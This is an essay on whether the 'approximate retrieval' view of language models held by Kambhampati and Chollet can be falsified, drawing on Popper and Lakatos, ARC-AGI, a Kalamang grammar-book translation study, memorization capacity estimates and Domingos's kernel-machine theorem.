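# Whether the approximate retrieval view of language models is falsifiable

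## What the approximate retrieval view claims

The approximate retrieval view is a position in the debate over whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can reason. It holds that a language model answers by retrieving and adapting patterns stored during training, without the guarantees or novelty that people expect of reasoning. The computer scientists Subbarao Kambhampati and François Chollet, who both published their accounts in 2023, have done the most to spread it. Kambhampati, a professor at Arizona State University and former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, works on automated planning, the field that writes programs to find sequences of actions that reach a goal. Chollet created Keras, a software library for building neural networks, and later ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles designed to measure how well a system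 handles unfamiliar tasks. An obvious worry about the view is that a defender can explain any success by supposing that the training data contained something similar.

### How a language model works

A language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. *Large Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "So long and thanks for", where the model assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". To produce text, a program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. After "all" is added, the probability of "the" rises to 0.77. A chatbot writes its whole reply this way.

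The probabilities come from pretraining. Engineers have the network predict the next token throughout an enormous body of text. After each round of predictions, they adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the right tokens a little more likely. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a network might learn a lot this way. Completing "The square root of 4 is" calls for some arithmetic, and naming the author of *A Room of One's Own* calls for some literary history. The dispute is over questions like whether a network that completes the first sentence correctly has learned the arithmetic or only the sentence.

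A pretrained model only continues text. Chollet's textbook *Deep Learning with Python* (2025) demonstrates this by giving a small pretrained model the question "How can I make brownies?", which it continues with what looks like a forum post from another person who wants to make brownies. Post-training turns such a model into an assistant. Developers train it further on instructions paired with good responses. Then they ask people to rank competing responses, train a second network to predict the rankings, and use its scores to tune the model.

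Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's r1 go through one more stage of training. In the textbook's simplified version, developers collect problems with known answers and have the model write several solutions to each, with some randomness. A program checks the final answers, and developers train the model on the solutions with correct ones, including the intermediate text. They then repeat the process. In practice, developers use subtler updates that also draw on the wrong solutions. A model trained this way writes more text before answering as the problems get harder.

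### Memorizing, interpolating and generalizing

Another chapter of *Deep Learning with Python* separates these ideas with an exercise that shuffles the labels on images of handwritten digits, so that a picture of a 3 may be labeled 8. A network will still learn to reproduce the labels of its training images, although they follow no rule, but it can't predict the labels of new images. The network has memorized the training labels, and Chollet compares the result to a lookup table.

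When trained on the true labels, the same network recognizes digits it has never seen. Chollet's explanation is that handwritten digits occupy a small, smooth region in the space of all possible images. One can morph any digit into another through a chain of images that nearly all still look like digits. The network fits a smooth surface to that region, and a new digit falls between the training examples, so the network can recognize it by interpolating.

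Generalization is a broader term than interpolation and means performing well on anything outside the training set. Interpolation produces what Chollet calls local generalization, which extends only to cases close to earlier ones. He uses "extreme generalization" for handling situations with little or no precedent. He writes that a network learning to land a rocket on the moon from examples alone would need tens of thousands or even millions of launches, while people, who worked out the physics, needed one or a few.

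### Kambhampati: guesses without guarantees

Kambhampati set out his position in a 2023 column for *Communications of the ACM* and revised it for the *Annals of the New York Academy of Sciences*. Both versions call language models n-gram models "on steroids". An n-gram model is an old, simple kind of language model that predicts a word from the n−1 words before it, in the textbook case by counting which words followed that sequence in a body of text. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) describes GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, as roughly a 3,001-gram model. This label correctly describes the model's input and output but doesn't explain how it makes its predictions. Counting cannot work at that length, because almost no run of 3,000 words occurs twice, so a table of counts would be blank for nearly every new prompt. The model must therefore have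 some way of treating different texts as alike, and the two sides disagree about how significant that is.

Kambhampati describes what language models do as "universal approximate retrieval", a phrase he leaves undefined in the 2023 column but explains in the 2024 version. A database indexes its records and returns them exactly, whereas a language model reconstructs a completion word by word from probabilities, so it cannot guarantee to return even a passage that was in its training data. Kambhampati attributes both the appeal and the unreliability of the models to this process, because the mixing that produces fresh-looking text also produces false statements. Retrieval in his sense is therefore looser than copying, and in the slides of a 2024 talk, *Can LLMs Reason & Plan?*, he wrote that language models "do not index and retrieve". Failing to find a model's answer in its training data would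 therefore not refute him.

Kambhampati's central distinction is between faking reasoning and doing it. A system fakes reasoning when it reaches correct answers through memory and pattern-finding. It reasons when it follows a procedure that can be proved correct, or when it can establish from first principles that its hunch is right. We cannot distinguish the two by correct answers alone, and he says the same is true of people. When an interviewer first asked why manhole covers are round, the candidate's answer may have revealed something about their analytical skill. Now it mostly reveals whether the candidate has studied lists of interview questions, and a language model has been trained on far more of those questions than any candidate could study.

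Kambhampati also argues from computation. Planning in general requires search, and harder problems require more of it, but a language model takes the same time to produce each token whatever the question. It therefore guesses at an undecidable problem (one that no algorithm can settle in every case) as fast as at a trivial one, and neither guess is guaranteed to be correct. This counts against a model that answers immediately. It has less force against a model that writes thousands of tokens first, because such a model can use more computation on harder problems. Kambhampati has given a separate account of reasoning models.

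He still considers the models useful. He divides planning into knowing the relevant facts (which actions exist, what each requires and what it changes) and assembling them into a plan whose steps do not undo one another. He thinks language models have a good deal of the knowledge but cannot do the assembly. He recommends pairing a model that proposes plans with an external program that checks them.

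Kambhampati argues that fine-tuning a model, which means giving it extra training, on thousands of solved planning problems turns planning into memory-based retrieval. If the model then plans better, he says, that would not prove it can plan. This bears directly on falsifiability, because it rules out such improvement as counter-evidence before anyone has measured it. He does consider it a fair test to change the names of the actions and objects in a planning problem, which keeps the logic intact but removes the familiar words that retrieval depends on. His group built experiments on that idea.

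### Chollet: a store of programs

Chollet (2023), in *How I think about LLM prompt engineering*, starts from word2vec, a 2013 Google system that represented each word as a vector, a list of numbers giving the word's position in a space. Words that occurred together in text ended up close together, and arithmetic on the vectors could capture relationships in meaning. For example, king minus man plus woman landed near queen. The space contained a small function, "make this noun female", which nobody had programmed. Chollet regards a large language model as similar to word2vec but much larger. In his view, it stores millions of functions, complex enough that he calls them vector programs, and one of them might rewrite a text in the style of Shakespeare.

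The prompt works as a query. In a request to rewrite a poem in the style of Shakespeare, the words "rewrite this in the style of" are the key that locates a program, and "Shakespeare" and the poem are its inputs. The store is continuous, unlike an ordinary database. A slightly different wording reaches a slightly different program, and the points between two stored programs are programs too. A user can therefore retrieve programs that training did not store, though some of the results will be inaccurate or meaningless.

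In 2023 Chollet presented the approximate retrieval view as a mental model, one useful way among others to think about language models. In the final part of *Deep Learning with Python*, he writes that these models cannot, on their own, build new programs while answering, and that their success at a problem has "nothing to do with problem complexity, and everything to do with familiarity". This later wording is the one to test, because a claim about what models cannot do can turn out false, while a mental model can only be more or less useful. The claim covers only models working on their own, and Chollet allows that a system can do more if it uses a language model inside a search over candidate programs.

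Chollet also distinguishes two senses of "reasoning". One is applying a stored template. His example is the equation ax + b = c. A pupil who has learned to subtract b from both sides and then divide by a can solve 3x + 5 = 2 (x = −1), 2x + 3 = 6 (x = 1.5), and every other equation of that form in which a is not zero. Chollet grants that language models do this, though badly, because they approximate an exact rule with a smooth curve. He considers it a higher-order kind of memorizing, in which the pupil has stored a method rather than a list of answers.

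Suppose someone can add, subtract, multiply and divide but has never learned to solve an equation. To find x, she has to notice that the left side comes from multiplying x by a and then adding b, that subtraction undoes addition and division undoes multiplication, and that she must undo the operations in reverse order. She arrives at the same two steps as the pupil, but she has put the program together herself. Chollet calls this synthesizing a new program and holds that a language model alone cannot do it.

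The two senses are easy to tell apart in this example but much harder in general. Chollet accepts that a model can blend neighbouring programs. He also believes that human intelligence works by recombining abstractions drawn from experience, since nothing people meet is completely new. So on his account, people and models both combine stored parts, and they differ in how far the combination reaches and whether it happens on the spot. In the essay, he doesn't say how far a blend can go before it counts as a new program.

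### Where the two men differ

Kambhampati and Chollet agree that a task's difficulty is a poor predictor of whether a model will solve it, but they disagree about what models lack. Kambhampati thinks they lack a guarantee of correctness, while Chollet thinks they lack the ability to adapt to novelty. A conventional planning program meets Kambhampati's standard, even if it is uninventive, because someone can prove that its plans are valid. Chollet puts a list-sorting program in the same class as a thermostat, however reliably it sorts. Someone who improvises solutions to unfamiliar puzzles and sometimes gets them wrong meets Chollet's standard, but she meets Kambhampati's only if she can also show why her answers are right.

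The same evidence can therefore count against Chollet's claim but not Kambhampati's, or the reverse. If a model solved four in five puzzles of a kind shown to be absent from its training data, but could prove none of its answers, that would be strong evidence against Chollet's claim, while Kambhampati could attribute the result to good guessing. If researchers instead found an exact procedure for multiplication inside a model, Kambhampati would have to concede that the model can guarantee correct answers, at least for multiplication, while Chollet could classify the procedure as a stored template. A defender who switches between the two standards as results come in will never have to concede. The claim also varies in strength, from saying that models nearly copy their training data to saying only that they learn from it, which gives the defender another way to avoid refutation.

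### What falsifiability asks

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934 in German, 1959 in English) that a scientific theory must rule out some possible observations. He later gave Alfred Adler's psychology as an example of a theory that doesn't. An Adlerian can use feelings of inferiority to explain both a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and a man who gives his life trying to save the child. Einstein's general relativity, by contrast, predicted the angle by which the Sun bends starlight, and the astronomers who measured it during the eclipse of 1919 might have found a different one. The approximate retrieval view risks the same problem as Adler's psychology if it explains a model's failures by saying that retrieval found nothing and its successes by saying that retrieval found something.

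Testing is less simple than Popper's rule suggests because a theory yields predictions only together with auxiliary assumptions, as the physicist Pierre Duhem observed in 1906 and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine in 1951. When a prediction fails, logic establishes only that the theory or at least one of the assumptions is false. The claim that language models retrieve doesn't by itself imply anything about whether a model can solve a puzzle with changed names. It implies failure when combined with the assumptions that no version of the changed puzzle was in the training data and that the new names block retrieval. If a model then solves the puzzle, a defender may give up either the theory or one of these assumptions. Developers of the leading commercial models seldom publish their training data, so a defender can easily blame the first assumption.

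Imre Lakatos, writing in 1970, accepted that scientists shield their theories in this way. He called a line of research progressive when its revisions predict new facts, some of which hold up, and degenerating when they only absorb failures. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory, supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated where to look. Astronomers found Neptune there in 1846. Le Verrier also proposed a planet called Vulcan to explain Mercury's irregular orbit, but nobody could confirm it, and general relativity eventually explained the orbit without it. A defender of the approximate retrieval view who answers each of a model's successes with "the template must have been in the data" keeps proposing unconfirmed explanations, as Le Verrier did with Vulcan. The reply becomes respectable if the defender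 says which template, where in the data to find it, and which related tasks the model should still fail.

The question is whether the approximate retrieval view rules out any observation that researchers could make and, if so, whether they have already made it.

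## Three readings of the claim and what each would forbid

People who say that a language model only retrieves may mean at least three different things, and an observation that refutes one may not refute the others. The Caesar cipher illustrates the differences. It replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, so a shift of three turns "cat" into "fdw".

On the stored-text reading, a model reproduces or lightly edits passages and answers from its training data. Such a model could decode "fdw" to "cat" if a web page in its training data gave the solution, but it would fail on a newly encrypted sentence. If this reading is right, a model cannot regularly answer questions whose answers are missing from its training data. Multiplication is an easy way to test this, because there are about 8 × 10¹⁹ ordered pairs of ten-digit numbers and only trillions of tokens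 in a large training set. A model that multiplied random pairs correctly could not be recalling the products.

On the stored-template reading, a model fetches procedures it learned in training, applies them to new values and blends neighbouring ones, but it cannot build a procedure for a new kind of task. It could decode any sentence written in a familiar shift cipher. The reading forbids regular success on a cipher whose rule a tester has just made up, unless some blend of known procedures amounts to that rule. Chollet takes this position in his textbook, and Kambhampati's version fits here too, since he doesn't think models look up whole passages.

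On the any-learning reading, everything a model does derives somehow from its training. Even decoding the made-up cipher would count as retrieval, because the model learned the alphabet in training. This reading forbids almost nothing. It would be false if a network could decode ciphers with the random parameters it had before training, but nobody expects that. It is also largely true of people if we replace "training" with "experience".

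The stored-template reading doesn't specify how wide a range of problems one template may cover. In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, Chollet said that language models can solve Caesar ciphers with a shift of three or five, which are common in online examples, but fail with a shift of nine. He concluded that the models had memorized particular cases and not the algorithm. If a model then decoded a shift of nine, Chollet's claim about ciphers would be false, but a defender of the reading could say that the model had stored the general procedure. Success on every shift wouldn't settle the matter either, because the alphabet allows only 25 shifts and a model could have stored each one separately. A defender who widens the template after each success ends up with the any-learning reading, so the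 width has to be fixed before the test.

### Four predictions

The stored-template reading yields four predictions, and its holders made three of them.

One reading is the textbook's claim that a model's success depends on how familiar a task is and not on how complex it is. Chollet (2023) had earlier proposed this as a hypothesis in workshop slides titled *The missing rungs on the ladder to general AI*, where complexity counts "not at all". Nearly every theory of learning implies that familiarity helps, so the riskier claim is that complexity doesn't matter. To test it, researchers would hold familiarity fixed and add steps to the problem. If accuracy fell as the steps increased, the hypothesis would be false as Chollet worded it.

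Researchers can't easily hold familiarity fixed while varying length, since long problems are usually also rare. The same slides report that GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit multiplications right. Few tasks are more familiar than multiplication, so a defender has to attribute the errors to unfamiliar numbers or an inexact copy of the procedure. If researchers call a task familiar only because the model succeeds at it, the hypothesis can't be falsified. Testing it requires a separate measure of familiarity, such as a count of similar problems in searchable training text.

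Another prediction is that renaming the terms of a task hurts performance. Kambhampati proposed this as a fair test, and Chollet wrote that developers patch the queries a model fails, but the model fails again when someone changes the names or variables. It is not obvious that new names block retrieval, since a model could retrieve a template and fill its slots with the new names. Chollet's slides also include what he calls a hard formulation, which says that every query that works on any model has an equivalent rephrasing that people would readily understand and that would break it. Nobody could refute this without trying every possible rephrasing of some query. A claim about how much accuracy drops on average would be testable.

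Chollet's central prediction is that a model should fail completely at a task that requires a procedure unlike any in training, and he built ARC-AGI around it. He told Patel that the solution to any ARC-AGI puzzle is an extremely simple Python program, so a model that could build even simple new programs should solve the puzzles.

The remaining prediction is inferred from the reading; neither man offered it as a test. If a model applies stored templates, its answers should depend on training documents that hold the answer or a close analogue, such as a worked example with other numbers. Removing those documents from the training data should do much more damage than removing the same amount of unrelated text. Chollet came close to this when he told Patel that models can fetch a program from memory as long as the code-sharing sites GitHub and Stack Overflow have many examples of it. Finding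 that the most important documents contain the answer itself would support the stored-text reading, while finding that they show the method applied to other values would support the stored-template reading. If the influence were spread thinly over many unrelated texts, that would count against both.

### What Chollet said would change his mind

Chollet spoke to Patel on the day he and Mike Knoop, co-founder of the software company Zapier, launched a prize of more than a million dollars for progress on ARC. Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of small input and output grids. The solver works out the rule that turns each input into its output and applies it to a new grid. Chollet maintained that each puzzle is new and requires only knowledge a young child has, such as counting and recognizing objects.

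Patel asked Chollet what GPT-5, then unreleased, would have to do to convince him. Chollet said he would need to see "a critical mass of cases" in which a model adapts on the spot to a task that is truly novel relative to its training data. Such cases could be observed, so his position is falsifiable in Popper's sense. But he didn't say how many cases make a critical mass, and he couldn't establish that a task was novel for models whose training data is secret.

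When Patel asked about a language model scoring 80% on ARC within a year, Chollet said the method would matter, since a model trained on millions or billions of similar puzzles would still be relying on memorization. He said someone could write hundreds of thousands of puzzles by hand and use a program to multiply them into hundreds of millions, covering most of what the test might contain. Later he said that 80% would quite possibly mean that models were on track for artificial general intelligence (AGI), as long as nobody had chosen the training material to anticipate the test.

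Chollet stated the proviso in advance, so it is a condition on the test rather than an excuse. Its weakness is that it depends on what developers intended. Test material can enter training data without anyone planning it, and Chollet's slides had already noted that ARC solutions posted on GitHub were in the training data of most language models. If a model trained on the solutions succeeds, that is little evidence against Chollet's view, but if it fails, that is stronger evidence for his view than failure by a model that was never trained on them.

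Chollet also specified which kind of success he would credit. A team led by Jack Cole had reached 35% on ARC with a small language model trained on millions of generated puzzles. Chollet told Patel that the gain came from briefly retraining the model on each test puzzle, and that without this step it would score 1 or 2%. Anyone can check this claim about the mechanism by running the model without the retraining. He regarded the retraining as adaptation, which ordinary use of a language model lacks because its parameters stay fixed.

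Patel's sharpest objection was that when models do deal with novelty, "then you just call it interpolation." Chollet answered that interpolation can't deal with every kind of novelty, because if it could, language models would already be AGI. But he was assuming that models only interpolate, which Patel disputed, and he gave no way to tell whether a particular success was interpolation. ARC is a better defence, because Chollet had set a limit beforehand on how far interpolation would reach. Patel's objection therefore holds against the general label but not against the ARC prediction.

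Patel also asked why novelty matters so much if a model has seen nearly everything already. Chollet replied that the space of possible tasks is infinite and the world keeps changing, so no training set can cover it, though he accepted that memorization could automate almost anything in a setting that never changed. On his account, then, a model could be enormously useful without being evidence against his view, so Patel could not refute him by pointing to jobs that models might take over.

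### A language learned from a grammar book

Patel's best counterexample came from Google. Its researchers put a grammar book and dictionary for Kalamang, a language with about 200 speakers, into a prompt for Gemini 1.5, a model that accepts very long prompts. The model could then translate to and from Kalamang. In slides about their own study of the case, Aycock and colleagues note that the first Kalamang grammar appeared only in 2022, which is why researchers think the language was absent from the training data.

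Chollet first replied that if Patel were right, models would do well on ARC. When Patel returned to the question, Chollet said he would assume that the model had "mined the required template" from its vast training data and was reusing it. He gave no evidence for this, so he was only redescribing the behavior after the fact. Testing his explanation would require first specifying the template.

A model with no Kalamang in its training data can't have stored a procedure specific to translating it, so any template it retrieves would have to be general. The template might, for instance, look up each word, find similar sentence pairs in the prompt and copy their pattern. A model working this way relies on word meanings and sentence pairs, so it should translate about as well without a paragraph explaining that the ending "at" marks the object of a verb. A model that builds its procedure from the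 rules in the book should translate considerably worse when such paragraphs are removed.

Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) ran this comparison in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, although they were testing the claim that models can learn to translate from one grammar book, not Chollet's remark. They separated the book's translated example sentences and word pairs, which made up less than a fifth of the text, from its explanations. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper version of the model, different parts of the material and scored its translations of 100 test sentences with chrF++, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

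| Material in the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Word list only | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Translated examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

When translating into English, the model did as well with the examples alone as with the whole book. Into Kalamang, the whole book was 3.6 points better, but most of that gap closed when the researchers laid out the example sentences more cleanly, with word-by-word glosses. The explanations beat an empty prompt, which seems to favour Patel, but a bare word list did better in both directions. Aycock and colleagues could predict the scores from how many of the distinct words in the test sentences appeared in the prompt, so the explanations apparently helped because they mention Kalamang words. A small conventional translation model, trained for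 about an hour on the book's sentence pairs, came within 0.2 points of Gemini with the whole book when translating into Kalamang, though it was well behind in the other direction.

The researchers found much the same in Nepali and Guarani. *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2026) cites later work by other researchers on 16 languages, in which grammar books brought only modest gains. For Manchu, *Understanding In-Context Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) reports that excerpts picked to match the grammar of each sentence improved results only slightly, although explanations helped in a few instances.

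The template that looks up words and copies patterns fits these results well, so Chollet's guess held up better than he had given reason to expect. But Aycock and colleagues used only one automatic measure and no human judges, because they couldn't find proficient speakers. Finding a rule in a long book is also a different problem from applying it. In the experiments in *Reasoning over Grammar* (2026), finding the right rule was a bottleneck, and models also had trouble with complex rules once they had them. Models did make some use of grammar when Aycock and colleagues replaced the explanations with a summary of features such as word order. With the summary, the model got up to 3% better at telling real Kalamang sentences from scrambled ones than it was with the examples alone.

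The results also don't show that the model brought the whole skill from its training. The Kalamang sentences were new to it, and seeing about 1,200 of them nearly tripled its score. Chollet can call that copying a pattern, while Patel can call it learning from examples, which is also how people pick up much of a language. The stored-text reading fails here because the model had no Kalamang text to recall. The stored-template reading survives in a narrower form, which predicts that a model that copies patterns should do badly on sentences whose structure appears in none of the examples, even when the prompt states the rule.

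Later work offers ways to check such predictions. *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026) has models translate using a formal grammar in the prompt. A tester who writes the grammar can make sure that no training text contains the language. *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (2026) sorts its test languages into ones the model has trained on, held-out varieties from a family it has trained on, and ones with no related training data. This split lets researchers measure familiarity separately from success.

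### What someone who has learned addition does differently

If a learned algorithm counts as a template, the stored-template reading seems trivially true. A child who learns to add also stores a procedure and applies it to new numbers. Patel argued that nobody says a child who can solve any algebra problem has memorized algebra, yet people call the same skill in a model memorization.

Chollet accepted the comparison. He said that people who learn to add are memorizing a program, and that what children learn in school is mostly memorization. He also described grokking, in which a network that has memorized its examples later arrives at a general rule, as memorization plus regularization (a pressure toward simpler solutions). He therefore holds people and models to the same standard, but it follows that a person adding numbers does nothing that a model with the right template doesn't do. An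 argument that models merely retrieve because they apply learned algorithms would also apply to most of the arithmetic that people do.

Chollet's answer is that people memorize but can also do something else. "We have a memory, but we are not a memory," he told Patel. The slides illustrate the difference with a series of short programs. The simplest returns 4 for two plus two and can do nothing else. Another takes any number and looks up two plus that number in a list, which contains a mistake. A third adds any two numbers correctly. The last takes a handful of examples and returns a new program that fits them. Chollet describes the step to this last kind of program, from fetching programs to writing them, as a "massive jump". A model with a general ability to turn examples into new procedures would count against his view.

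One might test for that ability by making up an operation, ⊕, and showing someone who knows how to add the examples 47 ⊕ 85 = 22 and 16 ⊕ 27 = 33. She may notice that it is column addition without carrying and work out that 58 ⊕ 64 = 12. A model that gets this right seems to have built a procedure from examples. But cipher clerks encrypted numbers using addition without carrying, and books about codes explain the method, so it may have been in the model's training data even if it is new to both the tester and the person taking the test.

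Chollet also made concessions that change the claim. He told Patel that pattern matching and reasoning lie on a spectrum, that people always mix the two, and that language models have some degree of generalization. When Patel suggested that a brain, too, must just be querying the right circuit, Chollet agreed and called the difference "a matter of degree". If so, a single surprising success or silly failure can't settle whether he is right. The remaining claim is about how fast performance falls as tasks become less like the training data, and whether it falls faster for models than for people. Researchers can measure that, but it is a much weaker claim than saying models can't reason.

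### Charges of bad argument on both sides

Some critics think the argument's reasoning is flawed even before any evidence is collected. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) describe the redescription fallacy, which is to conclude that a system lacks an ability because its workings can be described in plainer terms. By the same reasoning, one could argue that a piano can't produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings, or that brains can't think because they are collections of firing neurons. Such an argument needs evidence that a system of that kind cannot have the ability.

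Calling a language model an n-gram model on steroids, with no further argument, would commit the fallacy, but Kambhampati also argues that hard problems need search. Chollet told Patel that a model made of one big smooth curve can achieve only local generalization. Both try to give the kind of reason Millière and Buckner ask for, so the question becomes whether their premises are true. Chollet's premise is a mathematical claim about what curves can do, and calling the model a curve doesn't establish it.

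In *The Mimicry Trap*, the neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro accuses sceptics of holding an unfalsifiable view. He says they start out convinced that some kind of entity can't be intelligent, and when it does something that would count as intelligent in anyone else, they reclassify it as imitation, contamination or surface pattern. He finds the same habit in animal research, where each discovery about tool use in crows was explained away, first as instinct, then as conditioned reflex, then as specialized adaptation. He proposes asking sceptics at what point they would concede. They must answer before the evidence comes in, with a test that someone could run and that applies equally to people and animals.

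Chollet does fairly well by this standard. He named his test in advance and applies it to children, who in his view pass, though the test can't be fully carried out while training data stays secret. Kambhampati has more trouble holding people and models to the same standard of proof, because much of what people ordinarily call reasoning would fall short of it.

Gilestro also separates two kinds of complaint about contamination. Researchers who keep test questions secret, write them after training ends or search the training data for overlap are doing routine science. Someone who dismisses every result as contaminated, whatever the precautions, is making an objection that no experiment can answer. Chollet's proviso about ARC-like puzzles belongs with the routine precautions, but his remark about the mined template was a blanket dismissal until other people's work turned it into a hypothesis.

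Gilestro treats it as a warning sign when a critic objects to how a system works instead of what it does. This part of his argument fits the approximate retrieval view less well, because the view is a claim about how the system works, and evidence about its internal mechanism could refute it.

Other commentators make the opposite charge, that sceptics did make specific claims, which turned out to be false. Their favourite example is a 2020 paper by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, which held that no pure language model could complete the phrase "Three plus five equals". Models now complete it easily. The same paper imagines an octopus that listens in on messages between two people on separate islands and learns to imitate them, but can't help when one of them describes a new kind of catapult or needs advice about an angry bear. It is much less clear whether anything has refuted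 that example, because so much depends on what the octopus has overheard. Even the arithmetic example is a weak test of retrieval, since a model could have memorized the answer. Bender and Koller were also writing about meaning, not retrieval, so their failed prediction doesn't show that any prediction by Kambhampati or Chollet has failed.

Both charges can be true. Specific predictions can fail while the general claim behind them survives, if its defenders stop drawing predictions from it. The remedy is to link each prediction to the reading it follows from and count any failure against that reading.

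### Block's machine and the limits of behaviour

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that suggests no amount of good behaviour could refute the approximate retrieval view. A large, clever team with plenty of time and money writes down in advance a sensible reply to everything a questioner might say, and the machine looks up the reply and prints it. As Millière and Buckner report, philosophers generally agree that such a machine would not be intelligent, although its conversation would be as good as a person's. If they are right, intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its answers.

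Gilestro replies that nobody could build the machine, and in an earlier version of his paper he estimates that the lookup table would be larger than the observable universe. A rough calculation supports this. If only ten words made sense at each point in a conversation, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ possible hundred-word conversations, and the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Real models are much smaller than even their own training text. He estimates that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B takes up about 140 gigabytes and its training text between 4 and 15 terabytes. Such a model can still memorize particular passages, but it can't answer everything from a table.

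Behaviour can refute the stored-text reading for any system that can exist. The stored-template reading is harder to refute this way because templates are compact. The template for ax + b = c takes a few lines and solves infinitely many equations, so solving any number of new equations would not show that a model had done more than apply it. Behaviour can count against this reading when researchers know what was in the training data and can show that no template in it would produce the correct answers.

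Millière and Buckner suggest treating Block's machine as a null hypothesis, a deflationary explanation that researchers start with and try to refute, much as students of animal behaviour first try to explain a clever act by reflex or conditioning. They think that language models are more than Block's machine because they flexibly blend patterns from their training data into new output. Chollet could accept most of this, but he regards flexible blending as local generalization, while Millière and Buckner regard it as a possible basis for intelligence, so refuting the null hypothesis does not settle their disagreement. Millière and Buckner also hold that researchers must examine what goes on inside trained models as well as how they behave.

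Kambhampati's claim needs that inside view even more than Chollet's does, because no finite run of correct answers amounts to a guarantee.

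## Mathematical arguments about storage, retrieval and interpolation

For some tasks, calculating the storage required refutes the view that language models retrieve stored text. The sum of two ten-digit numbers takes about 34 bits to store, so a table of the sums of all 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs would need almost 3 × 10²¹ bits.

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much a model can store by training transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, on random strings. Random strings contain no pattern, so a model can predict them only by storing them. The models stored more until they levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with a trillion parameters could store about one in every 770 million of the sums.

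The rate is uncertain. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter for a family of small transformers, while *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits from earlier work. The largest model that Morris and colleagues trained had 1.5 billion parameters, so applying their figure to a trillion parameters is an extrapolation. But even if the model used all 16 bits that a parameter commonly takes up, it could hold only about one sum in 170 million.

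The table can be compressed, as a defender of the retrieval view might reply, but only by exploiting regularities in the sums, and the best way to do that is to store the rule for addition. The counting argument therefore rules out a store of separate answers but not a store of procedures, and it doesn't show which procedure a network uses to add.

A counting argument also shows that GPT-3.5, which Kambhampati calls roughly a 3,001-gram model, must be far from a table of counts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible 3,000-token contexts has about 14,000 digits. Most of those contexts are nonsense, but if only two tokens made sense at each point, the number would still have more than 900 digits. Even three-token contexts number about 1.25 × 10¹⁴, roughly eight times the number of tokens in a training set of 15 trillion.

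At 3.6 bits per parameter, the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 could store about 0.002 bits per token of its training set, so it can't have memorized most of that data, though models do memorize some passages. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) cites work in which commercial models reproduced much of the first Harry Potter book when given its opening words. It also confirms earlier findings that larger models need fewer exposures to memorize a passage. The claim that language models retrieve stored text is therefore true of some passages but false in general.

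When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorized samples until their capacity was full. With more data, they memorized less about each sample and began to learn reusable patterns. This counts against the stored-text reading, but Chollet could call a reusable pattern a template.

### Every trained network as a kernel machine

A theorem by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos seems to offer the approximate retrieval view a proof. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, argues that deep networks are approximately equivalent to a method that "simply memorizes the data" and compares new inputs with it. A kernel machine makes its predictions with the formula

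y = Σᵢ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ) + b

Here x is the new input and the xᵢ are the training examples. The kernel K measures how similar two inputs are, each aᵢ is the weight of one example, and b is a constant. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts the parameters in small steps that reduce the error. Domingos proved that a model trained this way satisfies the formula in the limit of infinitely small steps, if K is what he calls the path kernel:

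K(x, x′) = ∫ ∇y(x) · ∇y(x′) dt

The gradient ∇y(x) is a list with one number for each parameter, giving how much the output for x would change if that parameter changed slightly. The dot multiplies two such lists entry by entry and adds up the results. When the total is large, a training step that changes the output for one input will also change it for the other. The integral adds up these totals over all of training.

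The proof tracks the model's output for a new input x during training. At each moment, every training example raises or lowers that output by the example's current error signal times the overlap between its gradient and that of x. Summing these changes gives the final output as the initial model's output, b, plus a contribution from each example. The weight aᵢ is the average error signal of example i during training, with moments of larger overlap counting more.

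A tiny model shows how little this implies about memorizing. The model is y = wx, with w starting at 0, and its only training example has input 2 and output 6. Training raises w to 3, so the model answers 15 when the input is 5. In Domingos's formula, the whole answer comes from the stored example. The gradient of the output with respect to w is the input, so the overlap is 5 × 2 = 10. The error signal adds up to 1.5 over training, and 10 × 1.5 = 15. Yet the model has learned to multiply any number by three, however far that number is from 2.

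Domingos acknowledged that, unlike in ordinary kernel machines, aᵢ and b depend on the new input x. This is a serious concession, because one can write almost any function in this form if the weights may change with each input. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, found the dependence hard to interpret and pointed out that the exact result concerns the network's rate of change, which is a kernel machine at each moment of training. They also extended the theorem to steps of finite size, with an error that depends on the squares of the step sizes. Domingos left open whether his theorem holds for other variants of gradient descent, which developers of language models generally use.

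Even a perfect version of the theorem wouldn't settle the dispute, because it applies to every architecture. If gradient descent produced a network containing a flawless planning algorithm, the formula would describe that network too. The theorem can't be used to distinguish a model that retrieves from one that reasons, so it supports only the any-learning reading.

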